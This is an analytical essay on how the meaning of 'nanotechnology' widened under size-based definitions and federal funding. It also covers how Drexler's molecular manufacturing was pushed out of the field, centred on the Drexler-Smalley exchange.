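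People probably chose 100 nanometers as the limit because 100 is a round number. It is also a tenth of a micrometer, which leaves larger sizes to microtechnology, and machinists could make surfaces about that smooth by 1950. The European Commission's scientific advisers acknowledged in 2010 that the limit rested on general agreement and that no scientific evidence supported that value. An arbitrary limit can still be useful because people can apply it consistently, as they do with speed limits and voting ages, but being below it isn't evidence that things belong to one science.

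### Gold, soot, proteins, sunscreen and transistors

In the 1850s, Michael Faraday made ruby-red liquids by dispersing very fine gold particles in water. Many such particles are tens of nanometers across or smaller, and their color comes from the way the electrons in each particle move together in response to light. A gold bar does not produce color this way, so colloidal gold, as chemists call it, easily meets the conditions of size and unique phenomena. Faraday's work less clearly meets the condition of control, because he could not measure the particles. By 1973, chemists could set their size by changing the proportions of the ingredients, which would make colloidal gold nanotechnology a year before Taniguchi published the word.

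The basic grains in soot from a flame are often 20 to 50 nanometers across, joined into larger clusters. Nobody controls the grains' size in a chimney, so ordinary soot is not nanotechnology under the NNI's wording. It can still be a nanomaterial under the European definition, which includes accidental particles and the grains within clusters. Tire makers have long used carbon black, a manufactured relative of soot, to strengthen rubber. Its producers control the grain size, so making it fits the NNI's wording much better.

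Compact proteins are about 6 nanometers across, as Munshi and colleagues note, so they are well inside the range. A biologist who redesigns one also has a great deal of control over its structure. But a protein is often a single molecule, and the fuller NNI wording in the University of Rochester's *What is Nanotechnology?* refers to applications that are "not feasible" with bulk materials or even with single atoms or molecules. Read strictly, that excludes much of protein engineering. The European definition excludes single molecules outright. Without some such rule, most of biochemistry would count as nanotechnology under the NNI's definition.

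Sunscreen shows how an old industry could enter the field without suddenly changing its methods. Titanium dioxide is a common white pigment. Makers of industrial powders gradually got better at controlling the size of its grains and coating their surfaces, which opened up uses in sunscreens and other cosmetics. Jones notes that people then heralded these products as early commercial applications of nanotechnology. Grains a few tens of nanometers across scatter much less visible light than pigment grains do, so the cream looks clear on the skin while still blocking ultraviolet. This is useful, but ordinary optics predicts that scattering will fall as the grains shrink, so whether it counts as a unique phenomenon depends on how strictly one reads the phrase.

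Transistors had also been getting smaller for decades. In 1996 the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reported gates less than 100 nanometers across in home satellite television receivers. Chip makers meet the conditions of size and control. On the condition of unique phenomena, Tahan wrote that quantum effects were mostly a nuisance in advanced chips, because they let current leak. He would reconsider whether chips qualified when the largest dimension of a transistor fell below about 10 nanometers. Today's transistors contain layers much thinner than that, but a whole transistor is still tens of nanometers across, so they may still fail his test. The NSF counts computer chips as nanotechnology without applying any such test.

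Munshi and colleagues wrote that many advances ordinary research would have produced anyway were now being called nanotechnology just because one or more dimensions had come down to around 100 nanometers. They still thought some work deserved the name, such as carbon nanotubes and single-electron transistors, because it had features that a reduction in size could not explain. When people drop this requirement for unique phenomena, as Barrett did, the size definition covers a large part of modern materials science, electronics and biology.

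### Molecular manufacturing on the same scale

The size definition also covers molecular manufacturing. The arm in *Nanosystems*, at 30 by 100 nanometers, would fit the range, and the molecules it handles are smaller still. The desktop factory around it would be far bigger, as a computer chip is. But the definition that NIH posted in 2000 allows for larger systems if people control and build their components at the nanometer scale, which describes Drexler's factory well.

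Atomically precise manufacturing would meet the control condition more fully than any powder or coating. Whether it would meet the condition of unique phenomena is more debatable. Tahan remarked that a microscopic copy of an ordinary machine might not need any new science, but then withdrew the remark because surface and quantum effects would interfere with any simple attempt to shrink one. The ability to make large, atomically precise products would clearly be a novel application.

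Several people who used the size definition included molecular manufacturing in it. In his introduction to the 1997 survey, Dick Badami, who chaired a British review panel on nanotechnology, ranked the work by how many dimensions it controlled. He wrote that machining a surface flat to within a nanometer, which controls one dimension, was almost routine. Electron beams could draw fine features in two dimensions. Controlling three was the next goal, and molecular nanotechnology was "the ultimate." In the survey itself, UNIDO included Drexler in the history of the field alongside Taniguchi and Feynman, but noted that many scientists and engineers were skeptical of his ideas.

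Mihail Roco, who led the NNI, drew up a similar sequence in 2004, which Tahan reproduces. Its four generations of products start with coatings and nanoparticles and end with "molecular nanosystems," including devices designed atom by atom. The Foresight Institute describes its own interest as the small end of the scale. Drexler's project was therefore part of a much larger field when defined by size alone, and anyone who wanted to exclude it needed a reason other than size.

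## How the word spread to other research and to companies

The size definition let many people call their work nanotechnology without changing it, and from the late 1980s governments gave them a financial reason to do so. Suppose a chemist has studied fine metal powders for ten years when a funding agency announces a nanotechnology program. Her grains are 60 nanometers across, so her work qualifies. She can easily add the word to the title of her next proposal, and she might lose the grant if she doesn't. If she wins, the agency can count one more nanotechnology project, and its officials can cite the rising count when they ask for a bigger budget. The bigger budget then gives her colleagues the same reason to change their titles.

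Nobody in this chain has to lie, because grains of 60 nanometers are within the range. An agency redefines the word when it writes a definition into a program, but most of the spread afterwards is semantic drift, which happens through thousands of decisions about titles, company names and conference invitations.

An agency also has little reason to build a program around a word that doesn't already impress people. "Fine particle research" would have described the chemist's powders just as well, but a president would not have given a speech about it. Drexler's writings had helped make "nanotechnology" impressive, but most of the money the word attracted went to work other than the kind he had described.

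### Roco's campaign for a national program

In June 1992, Drexler gave Congress one of its first accounts of nanotechnology, telling Senator Al Gore's subcommittee that control over individual molecules could become the basis of cleaner and more efficient manufacturing. Gore was enthusiastic and already knew about Feynman's 1959 lecture. McCray credits Drexler and his allies with bringing the subject to policymakers' attention, but someone else built the federal program.

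Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer, joined the NSF in 1990 and soon helped start a program on making nanometer-sized particles. Its budget in 1991 was about $3 million, a small sum for the agency. Roco wanted to rid nanotechnology of exaggerated claims and make it a national priority. In 1997 he and two colleagues, Richard Siegel and Evelyn Hu, held a workshop in Arlington, Virginia, to compare research around the world. They estimated that the US government spent $115 million on nanotechnology that year. No national program existed yet, so they could only have reached this figure by applying the word to projects that agencies were already funding. Hu later told McCray that some scientists were uncomfortable because Roco seemed to have decided in advance that the American effort was too small.

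Roco's timing was good. With the Cold War over, scientists could no longer justify basic research mainly by national defense, and politicians worried more about economic competition. Japan's trade ministry had pledged some $225 million for nanotechnology in 1991. Physicists, chemists and engineers also resented that Congress was doubling the budget for biomedical research over five years while their own funding stagnated. A science lobbyist told the organizational researchers Granqvist and Laurila about this imbalance and said that the NNI was one way to get elected officials excited about the physical sciences (*Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, 2011).

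That purpose helps explain why the program needed a broad definition. A program for molecular machines alone would have done little for most physicists and chemists, but one that covered everything between 1 and 100 nanometers could support somebody in almost any science department and give each agency involved a share.

Roco led a working group of officials from these agencies, and the group spent 1998 planning the initiative. On March 11, 1999, he presented the plan to two White House advisers, Neal Lane and Thomas Kalil. He proposed about $500 million for the 2001 budget year, and by the end of the two-hour meeting the advisers favored his plan over the competing ones.

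### Selling the initiative, 1999 to 2000

Roco next had to persuade Congress. At a House hearing in June 1999, Smalley promised "a golden new era" and spoke of his own cancer and the medical advances that might follow. He also argued that nanotechnology was "intrinsically small science." The Superconducting Supercollider, a giant physics machine, had recently failed, and critics had said it would benefit a small elite and a single state, Texas. Nanotechnology grants, by contrast, could go to individual researchers all over the country. Trent Lott, the Republican senator from Mississippi, later backed the initiative partly because it might bring research facilities to states like his, which received little federal research money.

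The advocates borrowed much of their imagery from the people Roco had wanted to keep at a distance. Their brochure for the public was titled *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*. In 1998 Lane had told a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray traces directly to Drexler's writings. A physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that he remembered researchers "hyping way beyond Drexler" to win the money.

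President Clinton announced the initiative on January 21, 2000, at the California Institute of Technology, where Feynman had been a professor. A picture of the Western Hemisphere made of gold atoms hung above him. He recalled Feynman's question about what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. He asked the audience to imagine materials ten times as strong as steel, the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and tests that could find a tumor of only a few cells. Some of this would take 20 years or more, he said, which was why the government had to pay for it. The blog post *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* quotes another of his promises from that month, "molecular computers the size of a teardrop."

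None of these products would necessarily need Drexler's molecular machines, and the definition used for the budget did not mention them. Still, a listener who heard about arranging atoms one by one would have imagined something much closer to the machines in *Engines of Creation* than to a more transparent sunscreen.

Congress worried more about how the program would be managed than about its promises. Senator Christopher Bond, whose subcommittee controlled the NSF's funding, doubted that the agency could handle such a rapid increase in money, and another legislator complained that the agencies had no clear strategy for working together. Lobbyists for the semiconductor industry helped win members over during the summer. That fall Congress approved about $465 million, 72% more than the year before. California added $100 million of its own, which its governor said he hoped would repeat the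 success of Silicon Valley. In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed a law authorizing a further $3.7 billion over four years.

### "Nano" in titles

Researchers had begun to use the prefix well before Clinton's speech. In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) searched the Science Citation Index, a large database of journals, for papers with "nano" in the title. They found between 200 and 400 a year in the late 1980s, 1,677 in 1991 and 23,015 in 2003. Over the same period, the number of NSF grants with "nano" in the title rose from the low tens to almost 600 a year. Newspapers and magazines took up the word later. In Bennett and Sarewitz's press database, "nanotechnology" appeared in 183 articles in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003.

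Bennett and Sarewitz wrote that some of the growth "almost certainly" came from scientists who relabeled existing work to suit the latest funding fashion. They also thought that better instruments had made new kinds of research possible, and that money and new methods each led to more of the other. Counts of titles can't separate these causes. A 2003 paper on "nanocrystals" might have described work that would have been labeled "ultrafine particles" in 1985, or it might have reported something nobody could have measured then.

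Their explanation for the jump from 378 papers in 1990 to 1,677 in 1991 is doubtful. They attribute it mostly to new interest from federal funders, but the NSF's first program of this kind began only in 1991 and was tiny, and research usually takes more than a year to get from a grant to a journal. The database also began to include abstracts in 1991. If the search covered abstracts as well as titles, much of the jump would have appeared without any change in research. The later growth is harder to attribute to the database, as the annual number of papers rose almost fourteenfold in the 12 years after 1991.

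Jones, who has advised a national funding agency, thinks relabeling also came easily because some physical scientists were already turning from testing theories to making devices, work their colleagues had come to admire. Leading journals published more and more papers whose message was, in his words, "we made a nanowidget." He attributes the shift partly to universities, which had begun to care about patents and had seen biologists grow rich from their companies.

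He also describes how different fields benefited from sharing a name. Some, such as the effort to build circuits from single molecules, made impressive promises but had few products. Others, such as the manufacture of industrial powders, had products that seemed unglamorous. The shared name made the promises look more credible and the powders more exciting, even if neither side learned anything from the other's research.

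Many researchers who benefited from the label didn't find it useful for thinking about their work. According to Granqvist and Laurila, most scientists in nanoscale research in the early 2000s still described themselves as chemists, physicists or members of other disciplines, and found "nanotechnology" too broad and unfocused. One physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that it was nice to have something "so broad that failure is not an option." He compared predicting breakthroughs in nanotechnology to predicting breakthroughs in chemistry over the next decade. Such a prediction is almost certain to come true, whatever researchers find.

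These same scientists largely kept to the size definition when they spoke to outsiders. The word was too vague for their laboratory notes but still useful in grant applications.

### Who widened the field?

Granqvist and Laurila traced how the word's meaning changed between 1986 and 2005. They interviewed 16 people in spring 2006, including officials, lobbyists, scientists and members of Drexler's circle, whom they call futurists. They then analyzed 52 issues of the Foresight Institute's newsletter, 262 news and opinion items from the journal *Science*, transcripts of 12 congressional hearings and 327 stories from major newspapers and business publications. To avoid picking stories that suited them, they took the first articles from the 1st and 15th of each month. They recorded who appeared in each story and how the writers and speakers described nanotechnology.

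They divided the history into three phases. From 1986 to the early 1990s, the futurists' meaning dominated the American press, often in reviews of science fiction, while a few research bodies abroad used the size definition. For the rest of the 1990s, the press mostly kept the futurists' meaning, but scientists and officials began using the word for research at scales below a micrometer. The first journal called *Nanotechnology* had appeared in 1990, and Smalley began a nanotechnology initiative at Rice University. From 2000, the size definition prevailed in government and science, and journalists turned to covering business and laboratory news.

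*Science* and the hearings provided no evidence from before 1991, so the account of what American scientists thought in the first phase rests largely on later memories and a newsletter the futurists edited. The change in press coverage around 2000 is better documented because the sample of news stories covers the whole period.

Granqvist and Laurila concluded that the futurists influenced science more through stories than through direct contact with scientists. By the time Roco asked for money, novels and popular books had made officials and the public receptive to the idea. Christine Peterson, who co-founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, noticed the word spreading in March 1998, almost two years before Clinton's speech. "Sexy terminology gets picked up by wannabes looking for funding," she wrote in the institute's newsletter.

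In her complaint, Peterson leaves out the part that her own side, the futurists, played. In *Field Expansion and Contraction*, Grodal (2018) followed five groups from the early 1980s to 2005. She places futurists and government officials at the core of the field, and scientists, entrepreneurs and firms that sold services to the field at its edge. Grodal found that both core groups at first widened the field's social boundary (who belongs to it) and its symbolic boundary (what the word covers), because more members and a broader meaning brought in money and prestige.

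Granqvist and Laurila's chronology is consistent with this. The Foresight Institute held a small, invitation-only technical conference in 1989. It later opened the series to anyone, invited Smalley and the physicist Steven Chu to give keynote speeches, and drew more than 500 people in 2001. In 1998 the NSF and Roco's working group sponsored a forum alongside the institute's annual conference. The futurists gained respectability from these guests, who could still use the word in their own sense.

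The money then attracted people from the edge of the field. In Grodal's account, some of them stretched the meaning further to make the field grow, which brought in still more newcomers in a self-reinforcing cycle. The core groups began to fear for their identity and their access to the money, so they changed course and tried to use a narrower definition to keep out people they thought did not belong.

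Grodal places scientists on the edge of the field because she sorts groups by how strongly they identified with nanotechnology. Most chemists and physicists had another field to go back to if the label lost its value, so they could let its meaning broaden without losing much. But a word that covered everything would have been a serious problem for Roco's staff or the Foresight Institute.

Her findings also suggest that scientists were not alone in blurring the word's precise meaning. Many of the people who stretched it furthest were selling something, and the futurists helped widen its use while that served them.

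### Executives who used the label and executives who avoided it

The dissertation *Constructing nanobusiness* describes how people in business promoted nanotechnology and presented themselves as experts before anybody had identified product applications. They translated what scientists, critics and futurists were saying for their intended audience. A company could join them just by calling itself a nanotechnology firm, since few customers or investors could check the claim.

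In *Hedging Your Bets* (2013), Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley examined how executives used the label. Between 2004 and 2006 they interviewed 59 executives at 51 firms in North America and Northern Europe. More than three-quarters of the firms were start-ups. The researchers chose about a third of the firms at random from nanotechnology directories and found the rest through experts and other interviewees, so every firm had some public connection with the field. They then checked websites, patents and annual reports to see whether each firm worked with anything between 1 and 100 nanometers, and found that only 31 of the 51 did.

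The executives fell into three groups of similar size. Some claimed the label, some avoided it, and some hedged by using it with one audience but not another.

| What the executive did | At firms that worked at the nanoscale | At firms that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed the label | 46% | 25% |
| Hedged | about 34% | 46% |
| Avoided the label | about 20% | 29% |

A statistical test found no significant relation between a firm's abilities and its executives' use of the label. Even if there were no relation, a sample of this size would show differences at least this large more than a quarter of the time. But 59 people are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and executives at capable firms claimed the label almost twice as often as executives at other firms. By the percentages in the table, about 16 of the 22 executives who claimed it worked at firms that met the size test. An investor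 who relied on the label would have done slightly better than chance.

Executives' reasons had more to do with how they thought other people would react. One chief executive's firm had made the same kinds of products for 50 years. When "nanotechnology" became popular, he decided it was "exactly what we do" and began to present the firm that way. The founder of another company said that nobody gets excited about chemical technology because it makes people think of a smelly part of New Jersey. She used her company's full name, which contained "nano," when she wanted to create excitement, and its initials when she didn't.

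Others avoided the label for equally practical reasons. The head of an energy company that used nanoscale engineering kept "nano" out of its name because he thought it would suggest that he had no commercially valuable products. Another chief executive, whose company did have "nano" in its name, often played down the connection because too many firms were already claiming it. The word became less useful for standing out as more companies adopted it.

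Granqvist and colleagues tested only for size, and fewer firms would presumably have passed a test that also required new properties. Woolley had earlier applied a basic test of ability to 1,682 firms in five nanotechnology directories and found that only 298, or 18%, had nanotechnology capabilities. The share among the interviewed firms was much higher, probably because experts had recommended so many of them, and a recommendation was harder to get than a place in a directory.

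Manufacturers also used the label to sell goods to the public. According to Thompson (2011), companies were selling more than a thousand consumer products by 2011 that they said involved nanotechnology. The number shows how attractive the claim was, but it does not measure how many products actually contained nanotechnology.

### The label after 2005

By the time of those interviews, "nano" was also coming to mean just "small." Apple introduced the iPod nano, a small music player, in 2005, and the Indian company Tata later sold a small car called the Nano. Neither company was claiming that its product was made with nanotechnology.

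The word could also alarm people. In March 2006 about a hundred people in Germany reported breathing problems after using household sealing sprays called Magic Nano, and journalists wondered whether nanotechnology had caused its first health scare. German authorities found no nanoparticles in the sprays. The maker had apparently chosen the name because the spray left a very thin film on surfaces. Since 2013, European rules have required cosmetics companies to print "nano" in brackets after any ingredient that is a nanomaterial. Customers could easily take this for a warning, although companies had earlier used the word to advertise face creams.

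Some companies that had built their identity on the word gave it up. Harris & Harris, an American investment firm that specialized in nanotechnology and traded on the stock market under the symbol TINY, became 180 Degree Capital in 2017. Nanophase Technologies, which makes mineral ingredients for sunscreens, took the name Solésence in 2024. Oxford Nanopore, a British company that reads DNA by passing it through tiny holes, kept its name when it sold shares to the public in 2021. The "nano" in its name describes how the product works, so it remains useful even if investors no longer care about nanotechnology. These examples suggest that the prefix was more likely to last where it described the product, though three companies are too few to establish a trend.

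Public curiosity seems to have faded early. Google's index of search interest begins in 2004, and searches for "nanotechnology" peaked near the start and fell steeply over the next decade. Part of this fall is misleading, because the index measures a word's share of all searches. As more people came online, searches for everyday topics grew, and many academic words lost share. In 2011 Jones wrote that nanotechnology was perhaps losing favor in science policy. In Slate in 2016, a writer who had come to the nanoscale through materials science said he was tired of a mythology about nanotechnology that had lost touch with reality and kept coming back. He still thought people needed to talk about the subject, but in a different way.

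Scientists kept using the prefix "nano." Counts that include abstracts and keywords put the number of "nano" papers well above 100,000 a year by the late 2010s. These counts use broader search rules than Bennett and Sarewitz said they used, so the two can't be combined into one curve, but they show no sign of a decline. Many of these papers use words such as "nanoparticle" and "nanowire," which describe what was studied, so researchers can keep using them long after "nanotechnology" has stopped impressing people.

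Government funding also continued. By the NNI's own accounts, federal spending reached about $1.9 billion in 2010 and fell to about $1.5 billion by 2015. The White House then asked for about $2.2 billion for 2025, a record before adjusting for inflation. In 2024 dollars, however, the 2010 spending was about $2.7 billion, so the request was nearly a fifth lower.

These totals also depend on labeling. The NNI has no central research fund, and its budget is the sum of what agencies report as nanotechnology. An agency can raise its total by starting new research or by counting more of its existing research, much as Roco and his colleagues did to reach $115 million in 1997. Officials have little reason to stop counting a project while the initiative exists and Congress supports it.

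People seem to have used the label when it helped them. Some companies dropped it as investors lost interest and regulators attached duties to it, while agencies kept using it because they still had a program to report to.

But a technology's name can also fade because the technology has become ordinary. Chip makers now sell processors with features a few nanometers thick, and doctors have given billions of doses of vaccines that carry their RNA in fatty nanoparticles, usually without calling either one nanotechnology. It is impossible to tell from the budgets or the search figures whether the word faded for this reason or because using it no longer brought an advantage. The best direct evidence of motive is still the interviews from 2004 to 2006, in which about a fifth of the executives whose firms did work at the nanoscale preferred to avoid the label, even though it was then near its most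 fashionable.

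## How molecular manufacturing was put outside the field

When a word comes to cover more things, the old ones usually stay in. People now call a pocket computer a phone, but the phone on the kitchen wall is still a phone. Drexler's machines fit the size definition as easily as a computer chip does, and by October 2003 he seemed content to share the word. He told Howard Lovy, a journalist who covered the nanotechnology industry, that Intel's new 65-nanometer chips qualified. Lovy's account, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly*, quotes him as saying that people had misheard him as objecting to the new use, when he only wanted them to see that it was new. (In 1990 he had asked people to keep to the original meaning.)

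By the end of the year, Congress had dropped a study of molecular manufacturing from a nanotechnology law, and Richard Smalley had told Drexler in print that he lived in "a pretend world." The people who excluded molecular manufacturing from the field thought that it was impossible and that being associated with it was bad for their own work. The definition of nanotechnology by size gave them no grounds for excluding it.

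### Bill Joy's warning, April 2000

The trouble began when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired*. Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and "nanobots," or microscopic robots, pose a danger that earlier technologies did not, because they can copy themselves. Building a nuclear weapon had also required rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy feared that the new technologies would require only knowledge, so that a small group could cause destruction on a scale previously possible only for states.

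Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, since he had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped design three microprocessor architectures. On March 13, Markoff (2000) reported that Joy was urging scientists to step back from advances that might threaten the human species.

Joy used "nanotechnology" to cover both self-copying nanobots and molecular electronics. Recent laboratory progress in molecular electronics had persuaded him that computers would be a million times as powerful by 2030. Readers frightened by the nanobots therefore had reason to worry about the laboratory research too. Chemists and physicists had benefited from sharing a name with Drexler's machines, but the name now also linked their work to the machines' reputation for danger.

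This came at a bad time, because Clinton had announced the NNI less than two months before Markoff's story and Congress had not yet voted the money. Congress approved most of it that fall, so the essay didn't stop the program. But the fear lasted. In 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel about a murderous swarm of nanobots. In 2003 a House committee reported that the public debates over biotechnology were a lesson for the new field, and quoted a complaint by the National Academies that much speculation about nanotechnology was "wildly uninformed."

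Smalley argued that nobody could ever build such machines. Someone who wanted to reassure the public could instead have argued that they were many decades away, or that engineers could design them never to run wild.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley made his case in *Scientific American* in September 2001. The philosopher Otávio Bueno, in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*, quotes the main passages. Smalley began by arguing that a single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make 30 grams of anything, so assemblers would first have to copy themselves.

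Drexler had reasoned the same way in *Engines of Creation*, but the arithmetic shows only that a great many machines must be made. The individual devices in the factories described in *Nanosystems* don't copy themselves.

Smalley then gave two reasons why no assembler would work. To control a reaction, he thought, a machine would need a separate manipulator, or "finger," for every atom near the reaction site. Fingers are made of atoms, so they can't be thinner than an atom, and they wouldn't all fit in a space about a nanometer wide. This is the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom would cling to the finger that held it, so the machine often couldn't release it in the right place.

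Drexler replied that his proposal had no such fingers and did not need them. His machines would hold whole molecules rather than single atoms. Each atom in a molecule is already bonded to its neighbors, which keep it in place as the molecule reacts, just as in a chemist's flask. The machine only has to control where two molecules meet and which way they face.

Drexler's allies had studied one reaction by which a tool could let go of a sticky atom. The tool holds a small molecule with a reactive carbon atom at its end and pushes that atom between two bonded atoms on a diamond surface. It then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks one of the two bonds between the carbon atom and the tool, and pulls away to break the other, leaving the carbon on the surface. According to the Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle and a colleague worked this out with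 standard quantum chemistry and published it in 1998. They had not carried out the reaction in an experiment.

Smalley answered that a molecule contains more than one atom, so a machine would need even more fingers to handle it. This repeated the assumption Drexler had rejected, that the machine must grip each atom separately. Chemists make complicated molecules every day without doing this, so Smalley's argument fails against what Drexler had proposed.

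Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. He agreed that two molecules will react if a robot arm pushes them together, but said that most of the time it "won't be the reaction you want." Atoms in a reacting molecule can move in many ways at once, and an arm controls only a few of those movements. Drexler's answer was to choose different molecules or positions, or to build something else. Smalley replied that the reactions that would work reliably might make "a very, very short list."

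The answer depends on how many such reactions there are, which neither man could say in 2003. Merkle's calculation identified one candidate. Saw-Wai Hla's group had joined two carbon rings with a microscope tip in 2000, which showed that at least one reaction could be controlled mechanically. But a factory that makes a wide range of products would need far more reactions, each with a tiny error rate.

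### What the two men meant by "nanotechnology"

Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter dated April 20, 2003, and wrote again two months later after getting no direct answer, according to Salon's *Nano Inc. vs. Nano Think* (2003). The exchange appeared on December 1 in *Chemical & Engineering News*, a magazine of the American Chemical Society. The cover feature, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), printed two letters from each man, ending with one of Smalley's.

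Drexler began his first letter by saying that he had introduced the word "nanotechnology" for what people could do with molecular assemblers. Since others now used it for many kinds of work, he had tried to limit the confusion by calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing." In his second letter he listed protein engineering, organic synthesis and work with scanning probes as progress toward molecular manufacturing, though he thought achieving it would also take a coordinated engineering project.

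Drexler quoted Smalley as saying, "We should not let this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream scare us away from nanotechnology." Smalley treated the assembler there as something outside nanotechnology that could harm it, rather than as a doubtful branch of it. Baum likewise told readers that Smalley's conception of the field didn't include assemblers.

Smalley's argument that chemistry made assemblers impossible therefore also determined what he counted as nanotechnology. The size definition covers devices between 1 and 100 nanometers, but it cannot cover assemblers if nobody can ever build one. Anyone who accepted his argument could leave Drexler out of the field without changing the size definition.

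For much of the exchange, the two were also discussing different machines. Smalley wrote about the self-copying "nanobot" of *Engines of Creation*, asking where it would get its enzymes and how it would notice when one was damaged. Drexler answered with the factories of *Nanosystems*, which contain "no enzymes, no living cells, no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots." Drexler's books offer support for both pictures, so he was a little unfair to call Smalley's target a straw man, and Smalley was just as unfair to ignore the later, more careful design.

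A misreading made the dispute worse. Drexler had written that, "like enzymes and ribosomes," assemblers neither have nor need fingers. Smalley took this to mean that assemblers would use something like enzymes. He argued that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology," and certainly not steel or silicon. A machine that worked without water, he said, would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries."

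Smalley was wrong that enzymes need water. As the Foresight Institute pointed out, Zaks and Klibanov had reported in *Science* in 1984 that some enzymes work in organic solvents, and a few can act on vapors. This removes one premise of the dilemma, but it doesn't show that a dry machine could build diamond. Drexler himself answered that a machine could surround each reaction with other fixed molecules, which would do part of what water or an enzyme does. He referred readers to *Nanosystems* for the details.

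Smalley ended by treating Drexler's failure to provide "a working strategy" as a silent admission that the idea could not work. That doesn't follow, and Drexler had sketched a strategy. Researchers would use self-assembly to make simple molecular machines in liquid, then use the machines' partial control over where reactions happen to build better ones.

### Could the two sides have agreed on a test?

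Bueno thought the letters read like two people talking past each other, and asked whether their ideas were *incommensurable*. Philosophers of science call rival views incommensurable when there is no neutral standard for judging between them. In his account, Drexler thought of an assembler as a mechanical device, while Smalley thought of it as a chemical one. They also wanted different kinds of proof. Drexler thought it enough to show that a design broke no known physical law, and compared his work to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik. Smalley wanted to see something that a chemist could make and detect.

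Drexler and Smalley did differ over proof, and this explains much of the irritation in the letters. Their difference in concepts seems smaller than Bueno suggests. Drexler appealed to transition-state theory, the standard account of how fast reactions go, and Smalley talked about guiding molecules along a "reaction coordinate," an idea from the same theory. Bueno admits in a note that Drexler would accept that chemical theories were relevant. Two people who share a theory of reactions can at least agree on what to calculate next, such as how often a given tool would misplace its carbon atom.

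Bueno tried to resolve the dispute by looking at instruments. Drexler and Smalley agreed that nobody could build or control anything at this scale without suitable microscopes, so Bueno found it reasonable of Smalley to insist on detectable results, though he added that this didn't make Smalley's criticisms correct. But instruments are needed to build an assembler, not to calculate whether one is possible. Engineers calculated orbits long before they had a rocket that could reach one. A funding agency might still reasonably refuse to pay for a factory if calculations were the only evidence that it would work.

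In *Bounding an emerging technology*, the sociologists of science Kaplan and Radin (2011) looked at the role of magazines such as *Chemical & Engineering News*. They coined the term "para-scientific media" for publications that have close ties to scientific journals but also try to reach other readers. In their view, these magazines recruited Drexler and Smalley to represent two opposite positions, and so turned many separate uncertainties about nanotechnology into a single quarrel that would attract an audience.

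The feature fits this description well. It presented the two men as "two of nanotechnology's biggest advocates" and asked the yes-or-no question of whether assemblers were physically possible. A reader might instead have wanted to know which reactions would work, how long development would take, or whether a factory was more plausible than a nanobot. The physicist Richard Jones held a position between the two men that did not fit a two-sided debate. He thought engineers would do better to copy the soft, jostling machinery of cells than to shrink gears and conveyor belts.

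In *Clash of nanotech titans*, a 2003 post on his blog NanoBot, Lovy wrote that Smalley had won "in the public arena" and that Lovy's own print publication had elevated Smalley to the rank of the gods.

Kaplan and Radin also conclude that these magazines influenced policy. The feature in *Chemical & Engineering News* can't have affected the 2003 nanotechnology act, because Congress passed the act on November 20, eleven days before the issue came out. But Drexler's open letter had been public since April, and Smalley's 2001 article and the coverage that made him the public face of the field also appeared early enough to have affected the act.

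### Boundary-work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term *boundary-work* in 1983 for scientists' efforts to separate what counts as science from what does not. He observed that scientists draw the boundary in different places depending on their needs. They may use it to expel rivals by calling them amateurs or cranks, or to protect their independence by blaming people outside science for frightening consequences.

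In his letters, Smalley placed Drexler outside "real chemistry" and then asked other chemists to help undo the harm he said Drexler had done to children. He had recently spoken to about 700 school students near Houston and read the 30 best of the hundreds of essays they had written beforehand. Nearly half of the 30 writers assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of those students were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. The 30 essays were not a random sample, so they don't measure how many children were afraid, but they explain why Smalley felt strongly.

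Critics usually put molecular manufacturing outside the field by comparing it to science fiction. López (2004) recounts in *Bridging the Gaps* that in 1996, four years before Joy's essay, the journalist Gary Stix used *Scientific American* to compare Drexler's writing to that of Jules Verne and H. G. Wells. López found that the field's leaders wrote in a similar way. He compared *Engines of Creation* with a volume on human enhancement that Mihail Roco had co-edited, and found that both used the techniques of science fiction to bridge the gap between present abilities and future promises. Smalley, too, had called nanotechnology "the builder's final frontier."

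The people who excluded molecular manufacturing seem to have let in those who made bold predictions if they also did experiments, and kept out those who based such predictions on calculations. So they can't have drawn the boundary simply by how speculative a claim was. Drexler drew a boundary too, with his factories on one side and roaming nanobots on the other, when he praised Smalley for "debunking nonsense in nanotechnology."

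Boundary-work can put the boundary in the right place, as when astronomers keep astrology out of their departments. The people who kept molecular manufacturing out of the field had two reasons worth taking seriously.

They doubted that it could work, and such doubts predated the federal money. When *Whole Earth Review* printed Garfinkel's critique in 1990, the editors introduced it as the first public challenge to whether anyone could do what Drexler described. Thirteen years later, nobody had built an assembler. Drexler wrote that his analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny," but his allies at the Foresight Institute complained that skeptics typically ignored the research literature. If most skeptics had not read the work, their failure to find a fatal error in it is weak evidence that it was sound.

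They also didn't want to answer for promises and dangers that weren't theirs. A chemist who makes carbon nanotubes can and should test whether they damage lungs, but she has no way to test a self-copying robot that she isn't building and doesn't believe in, and she can reasonably resent losing a grant because of it. In *Two Cultures of Nanotechnology?*, the philosopher Bensaude-Vincent (2004) noted that many working scientists deplored the publicity Drexler's scenario received, although she found the controversy useful for showing what each side assumed about living things and machines.

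This second reason is weaker for people who had used the promises. The NNI's advocates had told the public about "shaping the world atom by atom," and some kept doing so while disowning the dangers. Drexler denied that his warnings were a reason to cut research. He had always argued that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies more urgent, and he predicted that false reassurance would lead to a backlash.

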